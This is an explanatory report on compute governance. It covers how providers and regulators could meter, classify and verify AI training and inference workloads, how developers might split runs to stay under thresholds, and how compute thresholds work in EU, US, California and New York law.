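# Metering, Classifying and Verifying AI Computation: Three Sources of Evidence for Compute Governance

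## What regulators want to know about computing, and three ways to find out

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", that developers need to build and run it. Researchers and officials measure compute in single arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chip-hours. To apply rules on large AI projects, a regulator has to find out what particular computers did, and proposals for doing so draw on three sources of evidence. Resource metering is counting how much compute a customer or a task used. Workload classification is inferring from outward signs what type of work the hardware was doing. Detailed verification is checking specific facts about the software, the data or the results.

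### Chips, clusters and thresholds

Developers build large AI models on AI accelerators, chips designed to carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, and Google's TPUs are another kind. Several accelerators usually sit in one computer, or node. A cluster is a group of nodes networked to work on a single problem. A data center is the building that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling. Clusters with tens of thousands of accelerators are very expensive, so many developers rent time on them from a compute provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Some developers own their clusters, and a firm that runs large clusters for its own AI teams also counts as a compute provider.

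The two kinds of computation that matter most are training and inference. Training sets or changes a model's weights, the numbers that make up most of the model. Inference runs a trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. Both run on the same chips, as do some graphics and scientific programs. Any such task is called a workload, meaning particular software running on a particular set of hardware.

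*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) connects compute with risk in both training and inference. New capabilities are likely to appear first in models trained with a great deal of compute. The amount of compute used for inference reflects how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work, which matters if the model is capable enough to do harm.

Some laws therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations until the government revoked the order in January 2025. Thresholds are attractive partly because they spare small developers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimated that the compute for a training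 run cost about $7 million at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and about $70 million at 10<sup>26</sup>. Those estimates used prices at the time and covered only the final training run, and compute keeps getting cheaper.

### Why a developer's own figure may not be enough

To apply a compute threshold, a regulator needs to know how much compute a developer used, and at present that figure comes from the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the arrangements of the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three relied on self-reported figures. None had an independent technical means of checking whether a figure was accurate, or whether a developer had disclosed every training run it should have.

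The worry about self-reports is mainly about incentives. Under the EU Act, a developer that stays just below the threshold avoids having to assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. Heim and colleagues thought that self-reports might become less reliable as the incentives to obscure results grew. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries. Neither argument depends on a documented case of a developer misreporting a training run.

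Companies now publish less information that regulators could use to check what they report in confidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose and found training compute among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may come from changes in the scoring, since the team left only 9 of its 100 indicators unchanged and made several stricter, but there were also cases of companies withholding information they had previously disclosed. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published a training compute figure of 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 2024 but did not disclose one in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped giving dataset sizes and training durations for several of their most resource-intensive systems,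 according to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index. Outsiders need these details to estimate a model's training compute. Companies that withhold them from the public may still report honestly to regulators.

Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers act as intermediaries, much as banks do under rules against money laundering. Providers already keep records on their customers, and a regulator could compare those records with the developer's own account. The proposal is weakest where the developer and the provider are one firm or close partners, because both then gain from rapid AI development and have a reason to collude on a false report. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggested additional outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and possibly direct inspection.

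### How much, what type, and exactly what

Heim and colleagues distinguished three things that a provider might establish about a workload. One is how much compute a customer or workload used. Finding this out is resource metering, which they called "compute accounting", and it doesn't require knowing what the software did. A provider can calculate usage from the hardware it rented out and the hours of use, or take measurements on the machines themselves. The older term can be confusing because *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) uses it for a different problem, deciding which costs and computation should count towards a threshold.

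Workload classification is for finding out *what type* of work the compute was used for. The basic distinctions are between AI and other work, and between training and inference. The paper divides the life of a model more finely, into design (experiments with model designs and data), training on a large dataset, enhancement (further training on a smaller one) and deployment. These activities tend to leave different traces. For example, accelerator use is usually constant during training but varies during inference.

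Detailed verification shows exactly what a workload contained, such as whether a developer used a certain dataset, what architecture the model has, or whether the developer really ran a safety test it claims to have run. Executive Order 14110, for example, had a special reporting requirement for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and enforcing it would need this kind of verification. Suppose two developers use equal clusters for equal periods, one to train a model on ordinary text and the other on genetic sequences. Their bills could be identical and the label "training" would be correct for both, so a regulator would have to learn something about the data to apply the rule.

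A provider can also verify the identity of whoever is renting the hardware, a check that banks call "know your customer". It can do this before any computation takes place.

### One cluster, three uses

To show how metering and classification fit together, Heim and colleagues imagine a customer who rents a set of accelerators and could use it for a single training run, several small training runs, or deploying a model. In each case the customer has the same "compute budget", meaning the cluster's total computing power over the rental period.

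By the paper's estimate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators 90 days at 34% of their theoretical peak speed. A customer who rents that cluster for 90 days could use all 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train one model, which would reach the American threshold and ten times the European one. The customer could instead divide the cluster into 20 groups of 3,000 accelerators and train 20 unrelated models with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations each, all below both thresholds. Or the customer could train nothing and use the cluster to answer users' questions with an existing model.

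Metering cannot separate these cases, because the total is 10<sup>26</sup> operations in all of them. It does give the regulator an upper limit, since no single workload can have used more than the total. If a customer used only 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year, no training run on that cluster can have reached 10<sup>25</sup>, and the regulator can leave the customer alone without learning anything about the software. However, the limit applies only to the hardware that somebody counted, and a developer might spread one training run over several providers.

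Workload classification can tell the three uses apart because it ties portions of the compute budget to particular workloads. Inference is the easiest to distinguish. To tell one large training run from 20 small ones, the provider also has to work out where one workload ends and another begins. Network traffic helps with this, because a single large run passes data among all the nodes, while 20 separate runs would form 20 groups of nodes with little need to exchange data between groups. If the small runs took place one after another, the regulator might want to know whether each started from scratch or continued from the previous run's weights, which would require detailed verification.

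In one scenario the paper describes, the developer first declares how it used its compute, for instance that it trained several smaller models and no large one. The provider then compares the declaration with its own records and flags any inconsistency for further investigation.

### What providers already record

How much of this a provider could do depends on the data it has. Heim and colleagues sorted the data into four categories, apart from the customer information needed for identity checks.

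| Data | Examples | Did providers already collect it in 2024? | Sources of evidence that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Hardware a customer requested, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Resource metering, workload classification |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, network traffic between nodes | Yes, for monitoring and maintenance | Resource metering, workload classification |
| Node readings | How heavily a workload uses an accelerator's cores and memory | Some providers did | Resource metering, workload classification |
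| Code and data | Software, training data, training settings | No | All three; detailed verification depends on it |

The cluster and node readings are telemetry, the routine measurements of hardware activity that engineers use to keep machines running well. They are less secure as evidence than billing records, which a customer would find very difficult or impossible to alter. A customer could change a workload to make the telemetry misleading, though this would probably reduce performance.

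Node readings also vary the most in how readily providers can collect them. Providers have trouble collecting them from "bare metal" rentals, in which the customer controls all the software on the machine. It would be unusual for a provider to take some of the finer measurements on an individual customer, such as counts of operations at each level of numerical precision, and doing so would need clear terms of service. Some readings might expose details of the customer's data. By design, providers typically cannot keep or inspect the customer's code and data.

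The evidence behind the table is fairly limited. The paper draws on interviews with six commercial compute providers, large and small, conducted between October 2023 and February 2024. It also uses the public privacy policies of Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave, FluidStack, Google Cloud, Lambda Labs and Microsoft, and research in which Google, Microsoft and Alibaba describe how they analyze activity on their own clusters. A privacy policy lists what a firm may collect but doesn't show that the records are complete or accurate. No major provider publishes its exact procedures for measuring and invoicing use, so the paper partly infers what data they hold from what any provider must have to send a bill. None of the six policies belongs to a Chinese firm, and policies for outside customers are a poor guide to what a company records about its own AI teams. The table is good evidence that the data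 commonly existed at commercial providers in early 2024, but weaker evidence that a regulator could have relied on it.

### The feasibility judgment of 2024

In their March 2024 paper, Heim and colleagues judged resource metering feasible for large training and inference workloads, with several possible methods. They judged classification of large workloads "likely feasible", but had two reservations. Researchers had mostly tested classifiers on jobs they ran themselves, under tidier conditions than in a commercial data center, and even a low error rate might be too high if a false alarm could reach a regulator.

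The authors judged that detailed verification was not possible without seeing the customer's code or data directly. Part of the obstacle was that providers promise not to look at customers' code without permission unless maintenance or the law requires it. Reading the code would let a provider check a good deal, but the authors rejected any scheme that depended on such access. They hoped instead to use trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that keep code and data secret and can attest to what they ran. These might let a customer prove one fact about a workload and reveal nothing else, though nobody had yet fully validated the technique in production.

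That judgment is now more than two years old, but Ansari's ratings of April 2026 were similar. He considered provider records already deployable and classification deployable where customers cooperate, but noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Researchers have since begun to do so. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a classifier against operators who try to deceive it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) use measurements of the electricity a chip draws, which an outside observer can take without relying on the operator's telemetry.

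Work on detailed verification has moved more slowly towards practical use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a device that would capture a cluster's traffic as evidence for later checks on what the cluster computed. The design covers only the hardware being observed, and finding undeclared computers is a separate problem.

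## How computing use is metered

A compute provider can estimate a customer's usage from the rental record alone, by multiplying four numbers:

*operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilization*

A chip's peak speed is the largest number of operations per second it can perform in theory. Utilization is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, usually well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Heim and colleagues call an estimate that uses these figures theoretical, since the provider assumes the utilization. The provider can make an empirical estimate by taking readings from the machines while they run. A developer knows the size of its model and the amount of training data, so it can also calculate the total number of operations from those.

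### How many chips a large run needs

The same formula can serve to check the figure of 60,000 H100s that Heim and colleagues gave for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days at 34% utilization. For the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, give 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The calculation then goes as follows:

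- At 34% of its peak speed, one H100 performs about 336 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second.
- Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds, so one chip performs about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations over the whole period.
- Dividing 10<sup>26</sup> by that number gives about 38,000 chips.

That is far fewer than 60,000. The footnote with the larger figure doesn't state a peak speed, but 60,000 chips would imply about 630 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, which is 64% of the figure from Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia. Keeping the higher peak speed but lowering utilization to 22% would also close the gap. One reasonable-looking estimate of the run exceeds the other by more than half because of a single unstated assumption.

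Utilization is harder to determine than peak speed, and 34% may be too high. Pedersen and colleagues found that training on a group of large internal clusters averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks, below the 35–50% they considered healthy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the main training run of a model on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18% after counting the slow periods that followed restarts. The table shows how much utilization matters for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days.

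| Chip | Peak speed (10<sup>12</sup> operations per second) | Utilization | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 50% | 26,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 34% | 38,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 20% | 65,000 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 34% | 17,000 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 21% | 27,000 |

A regulator who assumed 34% utilization for a cluster that ran at 20% would overstate its output by 70%. The right assumption also changes with the hardware. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia design for inference in which one group of chips handles the memory-intensive steps and another handles the arithmetic-intensive steps. This raises utilization significantly without changing any chip's peak speed, so a formula that used last year's utilization would underestimate output.

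### Counting from the model and its data

For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the usual rule is:

*training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens*

Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and tokens are short pieces of text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which is 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the model to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4 more. Inference needs only the first step, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token.

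By this rule, a dense model with a trillion parameters reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those count. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, the same 17 trillion tokens would take only 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, below the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, counts active parameters this way and adds a term for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. That term grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. In the Beam model's main training run, it was only about 2% of the total, and the developers left it out of their count.

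In *Estimation*, the notes to its database of AI models, Epoch AI prefers counting operations from the model and data where enough is known, because hardware-based estimates typically need more assumptions. An older guide, *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, found that the two approaches gave similar results. EU guidelines let developers use either, with an error margin of 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

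However, the methods can give different totals for several reasons, including recomputation. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later, so the chips do more arithmetic than the formula predicts. Repeating the entire forward step once would raise the work from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8, a third more. The Beam figures and the 6 in the formula exclude recomputation, but a counter on the chip would include it. Rules that set a threshold therefore have to specify whether recomputation counts.

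The formula can also be wrong for a particular model. Pedersen and colleagues found a job on 288 GPUs whose software reported 54% utilization, apparently one of the best results in the fleet, while hardware counters showed 26%. The software's formula did not account for an unusual feature of the model's architecture, so it greatly overstated the number of operations. This was an honest mistake in a company's internal monitoring, and Pedersen and colleagues say such errors are increasingly common as architectures become more varied. That is a reason to check a developer's calculation against the hardware even if nobody suspects cheating.

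### Taking readings from the hardware

Heim and colleagues list several measurements that a provider could use to estimate computing use empirically. Performance counters inside the chip record how much work its circuits have done. Traffic to and from the chip's memory indicates the number of operations less directly. Network traffic shows which machines are working together, and power draw rises with a chip's workload, though not proportionally.

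Pedersen and colleagues developed a method that calculates a chip's utilization from two readings. The first is the fraction of clock cycles in which the chip's tensor cores were active. These circuits are built for multiplying grids of numbers, and nearly all the arithmetic in AI takes place in them. The second reading is the clock speed, which a chip often lowers to limit heat or power. The method multiplies the fraction of active cycles by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum. A chip whose tensor cores were active for 40% of cycles, at 90% of full clock speed, would have a utilization of 36%. The provider doesn't need to alter the customer's software or know anything about the model.

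In controlled tests, the result came within 2 percentage points of the true figure after a correction for padding. (Chips process grids in fixed-size blocks and fill any gaps with zeros, which adds some useless arithmetic.) Agreement was looser across 608 production training jobs, where the result had a correlation of 0.78 with the utilization reported by the jobs' own software, although errors in that software caused some of the disagreement. The method gives a percentage. To convert it to a number of operations, a provider would have to know which number formats the job used, because chips have a higher peak speed in less precise formats.

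Power draw is an attractive measure because someone outside the machine can record it. *FLOP Around and Find Out* estimated the size of training runs on two linked Nvidia V100s, which are much older than current AI chips. It calibrated an estimator on some of 88 mock training workloads and tested it on the rest. A simple formula using power alone had a median error of 12.9%. Adding memory traffic and traffic between the chips to the formula raised the error to 15.1%, while a small neural network that used all the readings had an error of 10.4%.

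The researcher then ran workloads designed to mislead the estimator. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations appear to fall just below the European threshold. The results come from two chips in a workstation, and the person who built the estimator also designed the attacks, so they are a poor guide to what a determined company could do in a large data center. They suggest, however, that a regulator relying on power readings would have to investigate runs whose estimates fall well below the legal threshold.

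### Why a customer's total is only a ceiling

A customer's total is only an upper bound on the computation used in any single run, as in the example of one cluster with three uses. Heim and colleagues point out that this also applies to empirical measurements, because the provider cannot know that every operation it counted contributed to a given workload.

To calculate a ceiling that a customer cannot exceed, the provider has to assume 100% utilization in the fastest number format the customer could use for training. An estimate based on 34% utilization is a guess at what the customer probably did, and a skilled team might achieve higher utilization. For the 38,000 H100s in the calculation above, using 16-bit arithmetic, the ceiling is 2.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, nearly three times the estimate. It is still useful, since most customers rent far too few chips to come near it.

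### When a developer splits a run among providers

A ceiling at one provider does not cover the same customer's computing elsewhere, so Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of use, in operations per second, as well as the total.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations over 90 days, an average of about 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. If the developer uses four providers in turn, for 22.5 days each, every provider records a total of only 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But the rate is unchanged, so any of the four could see that this customer was computing fast enough to reach 10<sup>26</sup> within a few months. If the developer instead uses all four at once, with a quarter of the chips at each, each provider records a quarter of the rate and a quarter of the total. Neither number is remarkable by itself, so somebody has to add up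 the four records. The total also matters for slow projects, because a modest rate kept up for long enough will cross any threshold.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, turn this reasoning into a procedure. Their term "compute structuring" comes from banking, where "structuring" means breaking a large payment into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. They make five assumptions:

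- Fewer than ten providers in the world can support the training of a frontier model.
- Those providers can record each workload's chips, duration, network traffic and similar measurements.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large workloads to one another or to a central body, possibly under code numbers in place of names.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, and a delay to three years or more would leave its model out of date.

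The procedure first compares each workload with three limits, on total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A workload that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds any of them counts as potential training. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because a workload may be one piece of a larger run. For a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the suggested limit is 10<sup>24</sup>. The procedure then adds together each customer's potential training workloads that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the sum exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined rate is too high, someone inspects the customer.

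Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a workload won't help a developer much, because the developer can add misleading activity but cannot remove the computation that training requires. The one case they name in which the method would fail is training whose separate parts exchange almost no data. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 cut communication by a factor of about 500, but with models of at most a billion parameters on four servers. Seferis and Fist doubt this would work for frontier models, and think even a thousandfold reduction would leave a detectable flow of data.

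The paper supports all this by argument and doesn't test the procedure on real or simulated records. Two of its assumptions are especially important. The procedure adds up workloads by customer, so it works only if identity checks can link accounts that belong to the same developer. It also needs reports from all the large providers, including those in countries that may not cooperate with each other, which Seferis and Fist recognize as mainly a political problem.

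False alarms could be a bigger problem than Seferis and Fist expect. They want the rate limit low enough that training a frontier model without exceeding it would take at least three or four years. For 10<sup>26</sup> operations over three years, the limit would be about 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, which around 3,100 H100s reach at 34% utilization. A company that used a larger cluster only to answer users' questions would exceed the limit and be flagged for inspection. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections to avoid missing a dangerous training run. They expect few customers to be affected but don't estimate how many.

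### Accounting for every chip-hour

Treaties between rival states would need stronger evidence, since a government might help its developers hide a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a registry of chip use for such treaties. The operator of a data center records what its chips did, and a verifier checks as many of the entries as possible. The operator then tries to show that the remaining unverified chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are too few for a prohibited training run.

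The registry has to account for a larger share of chip-hours when the data center is larger or the run that the treaty forbids is smaller. A site with 50,000 H100s has 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 34% utilization, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 83 million chip-hours, so the operator can rule out such a run by accounting for roughly a quarter of the total. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes only 8.3 million chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for more than 92%. If the developer could reach 50% utilization, the required share for this smaller run would rise to about 95%.

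Unexplained hours also add up across sites. Ten data centers of this size, each with 1% of its chip-hours unexplained, would together have 10.8 million unexplained chip-hours. That would be enough for the smaller run if the developer could spread it over all ten. Scher and Thiergart regard progress in such distributed training as one of the main threats to verification, and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

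An operator can account for chip-hours in two ways. It can show that the chips did specific permitted work, for instance by letting the verifier re-run part of it. This is harder when the job involves recomputation, because if the job could have taken fewer operations than the chips performed, the difference might conceal other work. Alternatively, the operator can show that the chips could not have taken part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can still answer questions in text, but it cannot exchange data quickly enough to join an ordinary large training run. The verifier then does not need to know exactly what the chips did or how efficiently they did it.

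Keeping a registry is technically easy, and Scher and Thiergart thought that operators could begin within a year. Checking it is harder. They expected the techniques for re-running declared work to take one to five years to develop, and using them would require access to code that a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. The approach also works only if the verifier knows where the chips are, because hours on an unregistered chip are not counted.

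*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes an additional check with sensors outside the chips. A verifier would compare power readings with the declared workloads and look for signs of extra work: jobs that ran more slowly than expected, chips that drew more power than the jobs required, or electrical patterns that didn't match the declared workloads.

### Measuring a chip without trusting its operator

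Most of the readings described so far depend on software that the operator controls. Counters on current GPUs are easy to read, but someone with full control of the host (the computer that contains the chip) can reset, forge or suppress them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for a way to tell whether a GPU is busy without trusting the host or the chip. In their approach, a verifier sends the chip a task and times the answer. If the chip is also running something else, the answer should come late.

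They built four such measurements:

- **A search puzzle.** The chip tries many inputs until it finds one whose scrambled output meets a target. Each try needs a good deal of memory. Because the search depends on luck, the verifier has to average over many puzzles.
- **A delay puzzle.** The chip performs a long series of calculations in which every step needs the result of the one before. Extra processors cannot shorten the series, so the time is much more predictable.
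- **A matrix puzzle.** The chip multiplies large grids of numbers, which keeps its tensor cores busy. The verifier can check the answer cheaply without repeating the multiplication.
- **A memory test.** The verifier fills much of the chip's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that uses all of it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer takes longer.

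The team ran the search and delay puzzles on an Nvidia T4, a small older GPU, and the matrix puzzle and memory test on an H100. They compared response times with and without language models running on the same chip. Models slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more. The delay puzzle responded to work on the chip's general-purpose cores and the matrix puzzle to work on its tensor cores, so together they give some idea of which part of the chip is busy. The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of test data on the H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory. A model with 72 billion parameters left too little room on the chip for the test data, which caused a detectable delay.

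The team also measured how the tests affected a legitimate user's power use and speed over ten-minute periods. The three puzzles ran continuously, drew extra power and noticeably slowed the language model. The memory test ran only at random moments and had almost no effect on power or speed, but its test data has to stay in the chip's memory all the time. That data takes up sixty gigabytes, most of the memory of a standard H100, which leaves little room for an operator's own large model. The test seems better suited to chips that are supposed to be idle or running small models.

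Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that they set no formal thresholds for deciding when an answer is suspiciously late. They also don't report a false-positive rate (the share of innocent workloads wrongly flagged) or how often the measurements would miss real activity. Their technique for recognizing the kind of chip that answered can tell one GPU model from another but not two chips of the same model, so an operator might have an identical chip answer in place of the one under test. The measurements also don't prove that the chip carried out a given computation correctly. A delay shows that a chip was busy but not how many operations it performed, so the measurements might support a registry entry that certain chips were idle, but they cannot produce the total that a compute threshold requires.

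### Does the count track risk?

Even a perfect meter would be of limited use if the amount of compute had little to do with risk. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in Ansari).

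Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had given the main answer two months earlier in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They treat a compute threshold as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. Crossing it leads to further steps, such as tests of what the model can do, which can clear a harmless model. They accept that thresholds are insufficient by themselves and call them "one tool among many". Official and industry bodies have taken similar positions. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says that thresholds based on capabilities would be preferable but that compute is a useful proxy until they are ready.

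The filter argument works well for harmless models above the threshold, where a mistake leads to an unnecessary examination, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below it, which nobody examines. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest if such models are becoming common, and there are several reasons to think they may be.

As training methods improve, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls, by a factor of about three each year according to estimates cited by Seferis and Fist. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today could be matched with about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later. A government could lower its threshold as methods improve, or adjust the raw count for gains in efficiency, a measure called "effective compute" that Heim and Koessler consider highly promising. Neither approach would cover a developer that starts from an existing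 model. Ansari notes that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training run. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get comparable capabilities for much less compute.

Lowering the threshold would also bring in more harmless models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028. Examining that many models closely would be a large job for any regulator, even with the present thresholds.

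The type of training matters too. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that post-training, the further training that follows the main run, may improve capabilities far more per operation than the main run does. If so, the combined total becomes a progressively worse measure of what a model can do. A future model might use a fraction of the compute in today's thresholds and still far exceed the capabilities they were meant to catch.

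The biggest problem for a threshold on training compute is that developers can now improve results by using more compute for each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this might make a model trained below the threshold as powerful as models above it. But an older model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute without substantial further research.

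The same paper considers adding inference to the threshold and finds that the result would depend on both the model and how someone uses it. Providers can meter inference just as they meter training. But the meter could show the same number of operations for a customer who gives a million people short answers and for one who has the model work for weeks on a few hard problems.

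## What governments and chip makers already count

Several governments already attach legal duties to amounts of compute, but they count different things. A training threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train a model, while a capacity limit applies to the hardware that somebody owns or can access, regardless of how they use it. In nearly every case, the figure comes from a company that has something to lose by reporting it, and no official measures the compute.

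### The American rules of 2023 and 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used both kinds of count. A developer had to tell the Commerce Department if it was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and had to share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

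About 101,000 H100s have a combined peak speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so about 51,000 would be enough. The order didn't specify a number format, so the size of a reportable cluster was uncertain by a factor of two. At 34% utilization, a cluster with that peak speed would take about 34 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

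The cluster reports could have served as a rough check on the training reports. If a company disclosed a cluster of this size but no large training run, officials would have had reason to ask what the cluster was for. But the order did not set up independent measurement of either figure. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

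Another proposal, from January 2024, would have required American firms that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its ultimate owners, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The firms would also have had to report a foreign customer's training run if it could produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. They would have based these reports on what they knew about the customer's activity, and the proposal did not require them to meter operations.

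Cloud and internet trade associations objected that the requirement to identify all foreign customers was too broad. It covered free trials and applied regardless of how much computing a customer bought. A foreign student renting one small server would have needed an identity check, just like a company renting 10,000 accelerators. The requirement would also have affected American customers, because a provider can't identify its foreign customers without asking all customers where they are from.

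The government could limit the checks to customers who rent at roughly frontier scale. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed this in October 2023, with a compute threshold that the government would adjust as the technology changed. Few customers would reach the threshold, and a provider could identify them from its billing records.

This works better for overseeing AI development than for the proposal's other purpose, countering foreign hackers who rent American servers. The identity checks originated in a January 2021 executive order about those hackers, who don't need many machines for a cyberattack. A high threshold also gives an AI developer a reason to split its rental among several accounts, which the provider can link only if it has checked who is behind them. A threshold well below frontier scale would reduce this problem and still exempt nearly everyone.

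The proposal appears to have stalled. The Commerce Department took comments until April 2024 but had not adopted a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports. He did not also revoke the basis for the identity checks, a 2021 order he had signed at the end of his first term.

### Training thresholds in current law

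The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. It can try to rebut the presumption with evidence about the model's abilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

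The count is cumulative. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, it covers the main training run, the developer's later fine-tuning, and compute used to generate synthetic training data. Because the permitted error is 30%, a developer that estimates just under 10<sup>25</sup> operations might have used as many as 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and still have made an acceptable estimate.

This margin is fairly strict for hardware-based estimates. A wrong assumption about utilization can easily cause a larger error, so a developer using this method needs utilization readings from its own machines, not just a typical figure.

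Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Ansari's figure for typical fine-tuning was less than 1%, so few companies are likely to reach this limit, even if their fine-tuning gives the model dangerous new abilities.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. With the right documents, an official could repeat the developer's calculation, but the Act doesn't provide for routine readings from the machines, so the official would usually have to rely on the developer's own records.

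California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the developer. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. No one has to report a count of operations to the state, so a company decides for itself whether it is covered. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers and violations, and their reports might be the most likely way for the state to learn of a large run that a company had not disclosed.

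New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the same revenue test. Large developers will have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The state will still depend on developers for the figure that determines whether the law applies.

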